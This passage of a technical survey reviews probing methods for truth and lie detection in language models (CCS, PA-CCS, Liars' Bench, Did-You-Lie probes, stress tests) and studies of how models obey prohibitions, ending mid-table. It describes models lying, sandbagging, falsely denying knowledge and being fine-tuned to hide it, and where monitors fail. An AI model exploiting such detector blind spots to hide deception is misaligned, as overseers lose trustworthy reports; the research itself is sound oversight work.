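Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

For each affirmative sentence, a probe could output the probability that the sentence is "true and commonly believed", and for its negation, the probability that the affirmative sentence is "false or not commonly believed". The second description is the denial of the first, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, and the probe would satisfy the consistency loss exactly.

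This probe is somewhat artificial because it has to apply one test to affirmative sentences and another to negated ones. If it applied "true and commonly believed" to both, then for a truth that few people believe, both sentences would get 0 and the consistency loss would be 1. A probe for what most people believe, which Levinstein and Herrmann also mention, is a more serious case. People who accept a statement generally reject its denial, so this probe can apply the same test to both sentences and still have a low loss. Like a labelled probe for common belief, it would fail where people are mistaken.

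Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. However one divides the questions into two groups, for example by whether they contain an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" in the first group and the reverse in the second. Ten questions can be divided in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and only one of these matches the correct answers. They also proved that, for any existing probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss. This second theorem applies to a slightly corrected version of the loss, because the original favours low outputs for no good reason.

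The theorems show that such probes exist and that the loss does not favor truth over other features, but they don't show that training will find these probes. A linear probe can detect an even number of letters, for example, only if the model represents that feature along a direction. Which feature a trained probe detects depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and only experiments can show that.

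### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, read film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at detecting whether the label fitted the review fell to about 50%. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

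The second experiment was less artificial. Each prompt stated that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thought the review was positive or negative, and the researchers chose her opinion at random. CCS mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes could be detecting whether the label repeats the word used for her opinion, rather than representing the opinion itself.

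In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but did well on other topics. An overseer who checked such a probe only on other topics would conclude that it worked.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answers could still be read from the activations. CCS also agreed with principal component analysis (PCA) more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation and does not use consistency. This fits Schouten and Bloem's later finding that the consistency loss contributes little.

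### Cluster normalisation

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this is because the model also represents combinations of features, such as the XOR of the label and the random word. Suppose a feature is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It averages zero over all the "positive" texts, so ordinary normalisation doesn't remove it. But it always takes opposite values within a pair, so a probe that reads it has a low loss and separates "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs.

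Laurito and colleagues first group similar pairs, then normalise each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the feature is +1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The difference between true and false remains, because some of the "positive" texts in the group are true and others false. To keep the grouping from depending on truth, they group the pairs by the average of each pair's two activations, in which the difference between the true and the false text should cancel.

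The table shows the accuracy of three methods on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | CCS (%) | CCS with cluster normalisation (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues often found the distractions to be weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In the experiment about companies, they could not reproduce the effect in any of the three models tested, and CCS was accurate with or without the new normalisation.

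Cluster normalisation made almost no difference when the prompt changed how the model answered. In one test, Mistral-7B judged claims that included common misconceptions. CCS got 66% right with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. A probe may therefore detect what a character in the text would say, and removing the effect of distracting words doesn't correct that.

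The method may also be unsafe for pairs formed with "not", which Laurito and colleagues did not use in these experiments. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link a city and country that belong together, so this feature remains in the pair's average. If it is prominent, the method could group pairs by it, putting all the pairs about France in one group and all those about Australia in another. Every affirmative sentence in the first group would then be true, and subtracting the group's average would remove the information about truth.

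### PA-CCS and opposed claims

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) uses CCS to check whether a model's activations represent opposed claims as opposed. The method, polarity-aware CCS (PA-CCS), pairs a harmful statement, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles", with a safe counterpart, such as "Women excel in leadership roles". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four inputs. The probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No" are S⁺ and S⁻, and those for the harmful statement are H⁺ and H⁻.

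The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = S⁺ × H⁺ + S⁻ × H⁻

If S⁺ is 0.85 and H⁺ is 0.88, and the outputs for "No" are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.748 + 0.018 = 0.766, which indicates a strong contradiction. If S⁺ is 0.92 and H⁺ is 0.14, and the outputs for "No" are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.198. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

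The second measure, polar consistency, checks whether saying "Yes" to one statement gets the same score as saying "No" to the other. In the version that Sadiekh and colleagues published in 2026, it is

PC = ½ [(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

The part in brackets is zero when the scores match. The signs make the result negative when the probe scores one statement higher with "Yes" and the other higher with "No". Small positive values are good, but zero can be misleading. A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No" has a polar consistency of 0, because S⁺ equals H⁺ and the sign of their difference is 0. Its contradiction index of 1 does reveal the problem.

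A probe that detects only the word "not" can also score well on both measures, if it treats "Yes" after an affirmative statement the same as "No" after a negated one. Measuring accuracy at separating safe from harmful statements guards against this. In the dataset built around negation, "not" appears in about 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so such a probe would classify only about 53% correctly. Sadiekh and colleagues also warn against relying on any one of the three measures.

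The tests covered 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the larger models' layers and in under 2% of the smaller models' layers. The typical contradiction index at that accuracy was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe. An index of 0.41 corresponds to outputs of roughly 0.71 for one statement and 0.29 for the other. Models trained to follow instructions generally did better than their base versions.

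As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with a difference of 0.07 between the negation dataset and one that also included rephrased statements. So an extra token alone doesn't explain the separation. But the control can't show whether the models combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, because replacing the word removes both its meaning and the word itself as a cue. In one version of DeBERTa trained to detect hate speech, the pattern of scores stayed much the same with "ttt". Sadiekh and colleagues take this as a sign of robust representations, but it could equally mean that the model's scores hardly depended on negation.

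PA-CCS checks whether opposed claims get opposed scores, but not which claim the scores favour. In two examples that Sadiekh and colleagues constructed, a probe that accepts the safe statement has a contradiction index of 0.17, and one that accepts the harmful statement has an index of 0.20. The two probes have almost the same polar consistency. Finding out which claim the scores favour requires labels, as does measuring accuracy. The labels mark statements as safe or harmful rather than true or false, and some of the statements are about how people should behave.

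Many of the pairs aren't strict contradictions either. One pairs "Men should not show vulnerability" with "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". A person could consistently accept both, so a high contradiction index on such a pair isn't necessarily an error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, so people using the method don't have to label the answers, but they still have to check that each pair contains exactly one true statement.

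## Detecting lies that take the form of denials

The probes described so far mostly judge sentences that a researcher supplies, such as "Paris is not in France". An overseer usually wants to catch false statements that the model makes itself. This is harder to test, because it requires showing that the model had the right information when it said something false. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) define a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false, and they take its beliefs to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Under this definition, a model that names the wrong capital because it never learned the right one isn't lying.

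Many lies are denials, such as "I do not know the answer" or "I did not delete the file". Whether "I do not know the answer" is true depends on who says it, whereas "Paris is not in France" is false whoever says it. A detector therefore needs evidence about what the model knows.

### Early results on lies in conversation

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early method for detecting lies without examining the lies themselves. After a suspicious reply, the detector asks the model a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the answers. It seems to detect a tendency to go on lying, so it can miss a model that lied once and won't lie again, or flag one that is about to lie but hasn't yet.

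In 2024 Bürger and colleagues tested TTPD, their classifier built on separate directions for truth and polarity, on lies told in role-play. It classified 95% of replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The result was encouraging because TTPD had been trained only on short factual statements. Later tests on a wider range of lies gave much worse results.

### Liars' Bench and false denials of knowledge

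Kretschmar and three colleagues published Liars' Bench in 2025. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test. In one dataset, the model tries to convince the user that it has some property it lacks, such as being human. In another, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the prompt reveals a harmful purpose.

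The hardest dataset for probes is the harm-pressure knowledge report. The model reads a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, and has to say only whether it knows the answer. The reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowing an answer it has been shown to know.

Of the 139 lies that Llama-3.3-70B told on this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies were. A detector that ignores the activations and checks only whether the reply denies knowledge therefore has an AUROC of

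½ + ½ × (125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12. It was trained on statements paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and it read layer 20 of the model's 80. A detector that ranked every denial as more honest than every other reply would score 0.084, so the probe nearly did this.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40. Its AUROC was 0.936, barely above the 0.916 achievable from the wording alone. Nearly all of the 139 lies scored higher than the honest replies to the same kind of question, but the probe flagged none of them at the benchmark's cut-off, which is set so that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions exceed it.

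### Whether "not" causes the inversion

An AUROC of 0.12 resembles the inversion that Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated facts, although denying knowledge is different from using grammatical negation. "The answer is beyond me" denies knowledge without a negation cue, while "I have not forgotten the answer" contains "not" and claims knowledge.

A speaker can even deny something by making a true affirmative statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from the American court case *Bronston v. United States*. When asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, Bronston replied that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account. Berger trained truth probes on plain statements and tested them on similar misleading replies. With Llama-3.1-8B,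 the probe flagged 84% of lies but only 54% of misleading replies. Training it on statements placed in short dialogues raised the second figure to 74%.

The polarity-sensitive direction can't explain the 0.12 by itself. The mixed probe described earlier gives a true sentence a score of a + b if it is affirmative and a − b if it is negated. A false sentence gets the corresponding score with its sign reversed. The table applies this to the three main kinds of reply, using invented values for a and b.

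| Reply | Truth score | With a = 1 and b = 2 | With 5 added to every denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer." (honest) | a + b | 3 | 3 |
| "I do not know the answer." (honest) | a − b | −1 | 4 |
| "I do not know the answer." (lie) | b − a | 1 | 6 |

In the third column, the false denial scores above the honest denial, which is the familiar inversion. But for any positive a, the false denial still scores below the honest claim. Since 1,865 of Llama's 2,000 honest replies were not denials, this probe would rank about 93% of the pairs correctly. An AUROC near 0.12 would require denials to score as honest whether or not they are true, as in the last column.

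Grammatical negation could be responsible, since "not" also shifts a sentence's activations regardless of its truth. The shift could equally come from the reply's meaning, or from its resemblance to the polite refusals that chat models learn to give to hazardous questions. The formula is only a rough guide because it describes factual statements supplied to the model, whereas the benchmark's probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions. A direct test would compare the probe's scores for denials without a negation cue and claims with one. If "The answer is beyond me" scored like "I do not know the answer", the meaning would matter more than the grammar.

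### A probe with truth and polarity directions

If polarity were the main problem, a probe that separates it from truth should do better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested such a probe, Truth2D, which reduces the activations to one direction for truth and one for polarity, and compared it with logistic regression at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs on two of the benchmark's datasets. In the gender dataset, a fine-tuned model has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it.

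| Dataset | Depth | Logistic regression | Truth2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 20% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 66% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Denials of knowing the user's gender | 20% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Denials of knowing the user's gender | 66% | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Truth2D made almost no difference on hazardous knowledge and helped slightly on gender. In Gemma-2-27B, the inversion on hazardous knowledge was milder, but Truth2D again scored only slightly higher than logistic regression (0.38 against 0.35).

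This is evidence against polarity as the main cause, but it doesn't fully test TTPD, which requires matched affirmative and negated statements for training. Truth2D was trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and deceptive chat replies.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents false denials made under safety pressure in the opposite way to direct fabrications. They also point to the large gap between the training chats and the benchmark's prompts. Of the five training sets they compared, the one whose DolusChat lies were all omissions gave the best results on hazardous knowledge at both depths. This makes sense because a model that falsely says "I do not know" is withholding something.

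A probe trained on part of the benchmark itself scored 0.94 to 0.95 on these denials, so the activations do contain information that separates the lies from the honest replies. But that information could be largely about the wording of the replies, since wording alone gave a score of 0.916 for Llama.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. A detector that uses only the text of the reply would score 0.5 on this set. Activations can still differ because attention heads bring in information from the question.

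The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, however, so a detector can separate the two groups by the questions alone. For example, if a model knows more about biology than about computer security, a detector of biology questions would do better than chance. The researchers therefore also scored 1,000 random directions and used as a baseline the AUROC that only the best 2.5% exceeded, which was 0.733 for Llama. A detector's result means little unless it beats this baseline.

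Their first detectors failed this test. They had asked the model to play deceptive and honest characters, and subtracted its average activations as an honest character from those as a deceptive one. The three main directions they built this way scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on the identical replies. One of them, based on characters who deny knowledge they have, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on the full dataset (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5). But it flagged 95% of the honest denials as well as 88% of the lies. It was detecting denials, and honest denials were too rare in the full dataset for this to hurt its score.

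The same problem could affect a deployed monitor. If users often ask about things a model doesn't know, most of its denials are honest, and this kind of detector would flag nearly all of those as lies.

### The knowledge direction

Al Zami and colleagues then tried to detect knowledge instead of deception. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that a model of this size can certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. After every question, the researchers inserted the same denial as the model's reply, once as "I do not know the answer." and once in slightly different words. The knowledge direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of questions. Finding it requires no examples of real lies, and the reply can't influence it because both groups contain the same replies.

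The table gives AUROCs on the wording-controlled replies. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed. For Gemma, the replies share only their opening sentence.

| Model | Lies | Honest denials | Knowledge direction | Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 112 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
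| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 | 729 | 0.840 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 | 128 | 0.602 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 | 85 | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The result for Mistral is the strongest because it comes from over a thousand replies and the direction beat the random figure at all 16 depths tested. For Llama, the lower end of the 95% interval (0.728 to 0.852) is just below the random figure, and the ordinary probe did about as well as the direction. Qwen's margin is small, and Gemma's sample is too small to support a conclusion.

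Even the good results don't establish that the direction measures the model's knowledge. The two groups of questions used to build it also differ in topic and form, enough that a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. A second direction, built from more closely matched questions, gave almost the same results. But the unanswerable questions in both sets differ from the benchmark questions, which have answers even when the model doesn't know them.

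A small steering experiment provides some causal evidence. Subtracting the direction from Llama's activations raised the rate at which it denied knowing hazardous answers from 5% to 70%, although it still gave those answers when asked for them. Subtracting random directions of the same size raised the rate by at most 10 percentage points. Al Zami and colleagues call this run only suggestive. Adding the direction had no usable effect.

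The direction did less well when the replies were not controlled for wording. On all of Llama's replies about hazardous knowledge, it scored 0.865, but this fell to 0.349 when the researchers removed the part of the direction that responds to the wording of a denial. On denials of knowing the user's gender, it scored 0.861 in Llama, against a random baseline of 0.824, and 0.440 in Mistral, against a random baseline of 0.765. It also ranked lies below honest replies in some other tests, including one in which Gemma had been told to deceive.

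Detectors also miss many lies when their cut-offs are strict. Al Zami and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of a dataset's honest replies. Averaged over Llama's five datasets, the knowledge direction caught 21% of the lies, and the best of the six detectors they compared caught 47%.

### Asking "Did you lie?"

Another approach is to ask the model a follow-up question about its reply, such as "Did you lie?", and read its activations when it answers. This may concentrate information about honesty in a single, predictable token. But a model that keeps up a lie will answer "No", which is short for "I did not lie", so the method often still has to detect a lie in a denial.

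In one version, the researcher asks "Was your last response deceptive?", writes "No" as the model's answer, and reads the activations there. The Liars' Bench probe of this type scored 0.14 on Llama's denials of hazardous knowledge, hardly better than the 0.12 of the probe that read the reply itself. When Al Zami and colleagues read their main role-play direction at the same "No", its AUROC on these denials fell from 0.88 to 0.19 at layer 20. When they asked "Did you actually know the answer?" instead, the sign of every direction they tried depended on which word they wrote as the model's answer.

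In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) let the model choose its own answer when asked whether it lied. All three work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their Did-You-Lie probe (DYL) reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". Its training examples include honest replies followed by "no", lies followed by a confession, and lies followed by a denial. Because "no" follows both honest replies and some lies, the probe can't separate them by that word alone. But "yes" always follows a lie in training, because the researchers discarded false confessions.

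They tested DYL and three other detectors on two kinds of lie. Some models lied because a prompt told them to or gave them a reason to. Others were versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 models that the researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. One such model had learned that the user was female and chose feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew, then replied that it had no information.

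| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

On the trained liars, the probe on the reply had the same AUROC as DYL, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Its scores ranked lies above honest replies to some extent, but the cut-off, chosen on ordinary conversations, barely separated the two.

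The researchers also asked the gender models about the user's age and hair colour. An honest model would normally deny knowing those too, so a detector that only flagged denials would gain little on this test. When the model was prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to hide the user's gender, DYL had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Its drop on the fine-tuned versions therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning and not from the denials themselves. The probe on the reply failed in both cases.

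The fourth detector, a language model that read the whole transcript including the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. This score is inflated because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. Without such reasoning, the detector would see only the denial, "I don't have any information about your gender". Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

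A developer could also train the model to answer the follow-up question correctly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with one of two letters, using lies that open models had told in 12 settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting without any training.

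The pattern of successes suggests that these detectors also learned what particular lies look like. Training on one set of false claims of inability helped detect another, in which models deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on models that hide their abilities learns to recognize denials of ability, much as the role-play direction came to detect denials of knowledge. They fine-tuned the models' answers rather than probing activations, so their result concerns a different method from DYL.

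Without fine-tuning, larger models did better. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, and models of all sizes judged a transcript more accurately when asked about "the assistant" rather than "you". This may not help with false denials of knowledge, because the transcript doesn't show what the speaker knows. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a judge model was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but couldn't detect the denials of hazardous knowledge.

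Uncertain labels affect all these comparisons. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check. Cooney and colleagues had a model review Llama's replies in the Liars' Bench dataset of multiple-choice answers. In 34% of the cases labelled as lies, the reviewing model disagreed with the answer marked as correct. They estimate that about a third of the source questions may have faulty answer keys. The denials of hazardous knowledge draw on the same source, so some of the denials labelled as lies may be honest.

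### Compliance, likelihood and other stand-ins for truth

Features other than negation can also mislead a lie detector. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests in which some other feature points the opposite way from truth.

In the compliance test, the model has to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule by using round brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples and a scoring rule reward wrong answers, so the model gives a false answer a higher probability than a true one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but is not told to state it.

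The researchers also collected 8,916 replies from three models, with and without prompts to play one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. They placed true and false replies after the same character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. They count a false reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Some people would find this definition too broad, since an actor who says something false in character isn't lying.

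The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. A high score means that the probe ranks true replies as more honest.

| Probe | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, plain statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Truth probe, statements in chat form | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DYL | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

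Both truth probes were trained on affirmative and negated statements, as in Marks and Tegmark and in Bürger and colleagues. On the compliance test, they still almost always ranked the false answer as more honest. A chat model's training rewards both honesty and following instructions, so the two tend to occur together in ordinary data, and adding negated statements to the probes' training data doesn't remove that correlation.

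Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, trained the new probe on affirmative and negated statements, as well as yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In these questions, the false answer is both compliant and more probable, so the probe can't use either feature as a substitute for truth. The negated statements likewise keep it from using polarity as a substitute.

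The new probe's perfect scores on tests of the features that its training data were designed to separate from truth are unsurprising. Its result on the role-play replies is better evidence, because its training data included no such characters. The best earlier probe, trained on DolusChat, scored 0.901 on those replies.

DYL's score of 0.328 on role-play shows how a follow-up question can mislead. The model is still in character when it is asked the question, and a true statement that the earth is round contradicts what a flat-earther believes, so the model may treat the true reply as the lie. Avoiding the three known stand-ins isn't enough to prevent this. On Gemma 4 31B, DYL was nearly perfect on all three stress tests but scored only 0.171 on the role-play replies, so it must have been tracking something the tests don't cover.

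Compliance might also help explain the inverted scores on Liars' Bench. Chat models learn to withhold hazardous information, so "I do not know the answer" may count as the compliant reply to a question about biological weapons. A probe that detects compliance instead of honesty would then score the lie as honest. Running the new probe on those denials, including the ones with identical wording, would test this explanation.

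## Rules written as prohibitions

Developers steer language models largely through written rules, many of them negative. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents (programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands), quotes instructions such as "Never create files unless they're absolutely necessary." A model can break such a rule because it mishandles the negation, but also because it has a strong tendency toward the forbidden behaviour, because it prioritises another instruction, or because the rule came much earlier in a long conversation. Rewording the rule helps with only some of these problems.

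### Words, actions and qualities

A prohibition can apply to words ("Do not say 'Paris'"), actions ("Do not delete the database") or qualities ("Do not be condescending"). The difference matters mainly for checking whether a model has complied. A program can search a reply for a word and can often block an action before it happens, but someone has to judge whether a reply is condescending.

Rules about words are easy to check only when it is clear what counts as a violation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on writing without a particular letter and sorted their 5,267 failures by type. In 46 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, the model restated the rule and used the letter in doing so. In 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, the model explained that the task was infeasible, and the explanation contained the letter. A program that only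 searches for the letter can't distinguish these replies from ones that ignored the rule.

The rule "Do not delete files that are not backed up" is ambiguous in scope. Normally, "that are not backed up" limits the rule to files without a backup. But a hurried user may mean it as a reason, as in "Do not delete files, which are not backed up". The user then means that no files are backed up, so the agent must not delete any. Even on the normal reading, the rule leaves open whether the agent may delete files that are backed up, and an agent trying to free disk space might assume that it may.

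The rule also contains two negation cues, and missing either is dangerous. Without the first "not", it becomes an order to delete the files that nobody can recover. Without the second, it protects only the files that have backups.

### The pull of a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often a model says a word it has just been told not to say. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is" or "Spill the". Each prompt asked for a single word. A second version of each prompt added an instruction not to use that answer ("Paris" or "beans").

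Rana calls the pull of the forbidden word semantic pressure and measures it as the probability that the model's first word is the forbidden one when nothing forbids it:

P₀ = sum over spellings of (probability of the spelling × probability that the word ends there)

The sum covers variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The last factor excludes longer words, such as "Parisian". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and the word ends there 98% of the time, that spelling adds 0.882 to P₀.

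With the prohibition in place, Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2, in 21 to 22% when it was between 0.4 and 0.8, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. A logistic curve fits the trend:

chance of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The curve gives 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when P₀ is 1. It describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it. The prohibition clearly had an effect, because without it the word would have been the answer at least 80% of the time in the highest group.

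Telling a model not to use a word can also make that word more likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and in 13% of those where it didn't. A likely reason is that the instruction contains the word, and text that has just mentioned Paris is more likely to mention it again. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) had already found the same effect in some models told not to use certain words.

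This effect is easy to overstate. Across the 1,004 prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the instruction raised the word's probability by less than 1 percentage point on average. The probability rose by 41 points in the failures and fell by 2 points in the successes. But a word that starts below 20% can hardly become the model's first choice unless its probability rises, so much of the increase in the failures follows from how Rana defines failure. In the group with the highest P₀, the instruction lowered the probability by about 56 points on average. Most failures there occurred because the instruction didn't lower the word's probability enough, not because it made the word more likely.

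All these figures come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and the task was unusually hard. The prompts were chosen to have a single best answer, so obeying the rule generally meant giving a worse one. A chatbot told not to mention a company's competitor still has plenty of good replies, so violations might be rarer.

### Negated instructions and model size

In an early study, larger models did better with ordinary instructions but worse with negated ones. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reversed the instructions for nine existing tasks, so that "Generate the correct answer" became "Generate the incorrect answer". They tested GPT-3 and OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

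The average of the two scores stayed near 50%, as expected if a model ignores the change. With two options, a model that picks the originally correct one 80% of the time whatever the instruction scores 80% on the original version and 20% on the reversed one. A better model that also ignores the instruction might score 90% and 10%. Versions trained to follow instructions showed the same trend, and fine-tuning on reversed instructions made the models worse at the original ones. Three 13-year-olds tested on three of the tasks scored about 31 points higher on average than the best method for the models.

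These instructions ask for a bad answer instead of ruling something out, so they are not really prohibitions. They use words such as "incorrect", "inappropriate" and "unnatural", never "do not". A model trained to be helpful might fail to give a wrong answer even if it has processed the word "incorrect" properly.

Later studies found that the decline on negated questions can reverse as models grow further. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) used items such as "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored close to chance, and many model families fell below chance once their training passed about 10²² arithmetic operations. Zhang and colleagues used the same test and found that performance recovered at larger sizes, but only with stronger model families or better prompts. The trend from 2022 therefore describes the models of that time and doesn't justify predicting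 that today's larger models will be worse at following prohibitions. However, Yoon and colleagues showed that size alone hasn't solved the problem of negated questions.

### "Should" and "should not"

A model that ignored "not" in an ethical rule might approve of what the rule forbids. Elkins and Chun (2026) looked for such reversals in 16 models in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (earlier titled *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*). They wrote 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should rob the store, or with one that he should not.

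A model with a settled view should agree with one proposal and disagree with the other. If it has to choose each time, its two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%. The table gives these rates, with the figures for "should not" calculated from the published rates of disagreement.

| Models | Agreed with "should" (%) | Agreed with "should not" (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24 | 23 | 47 |
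| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 66 | 91 |
| Four Chinese models | 37 | 79 | 116 |

The small models agreed with both proposals at almost the same rate, as they would if they ignored "not". But a model that usually answers "disagree", whatever the proposal, would give the same result.

Individual dilemmas fit the second explanation better. In the robbery case, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never with "should not". If they had ignored "not", they would have agreed with both about 52% of the time. In a case about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, they always agreed that the soldier should fire and never that the soldier should not. Elkins and Chun describe this as ignoring the negation, but by their own measure these answers are perfectly consistent.

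In the headline result, the small models endorsed the action 77% of the time when the proposal said "should not", but this figure counts every disagreement with the proposal as support for the action. Two people read 198 responses from all the models, including the written reasons. Of the 102 responses that the automatic measure counted as support, 39 did not support the action, and 25 of those gave reasons against it. After correction, the models supported the action an estimated 34% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 26% when it said "should not". The models did contradict themselves, but the corrected figures don't show that they generally read "should not" as "should".

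The models had to give a verdict before their reasons, which probably made them more sensitive to wording. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version that doesn't. Elkins and Chun also point out that judging what a repairman should do is a different task from obeying a rule, so the results don't measure how often models break prohibitions in their own instructions.

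### Long conversations and strong habits

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) directly tested whether models obey rules. Twelve models read a file with eight formatting rules, then worked through a simulated software fault. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the researcher asked for a detailed report and checked it against the rules. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25.

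| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
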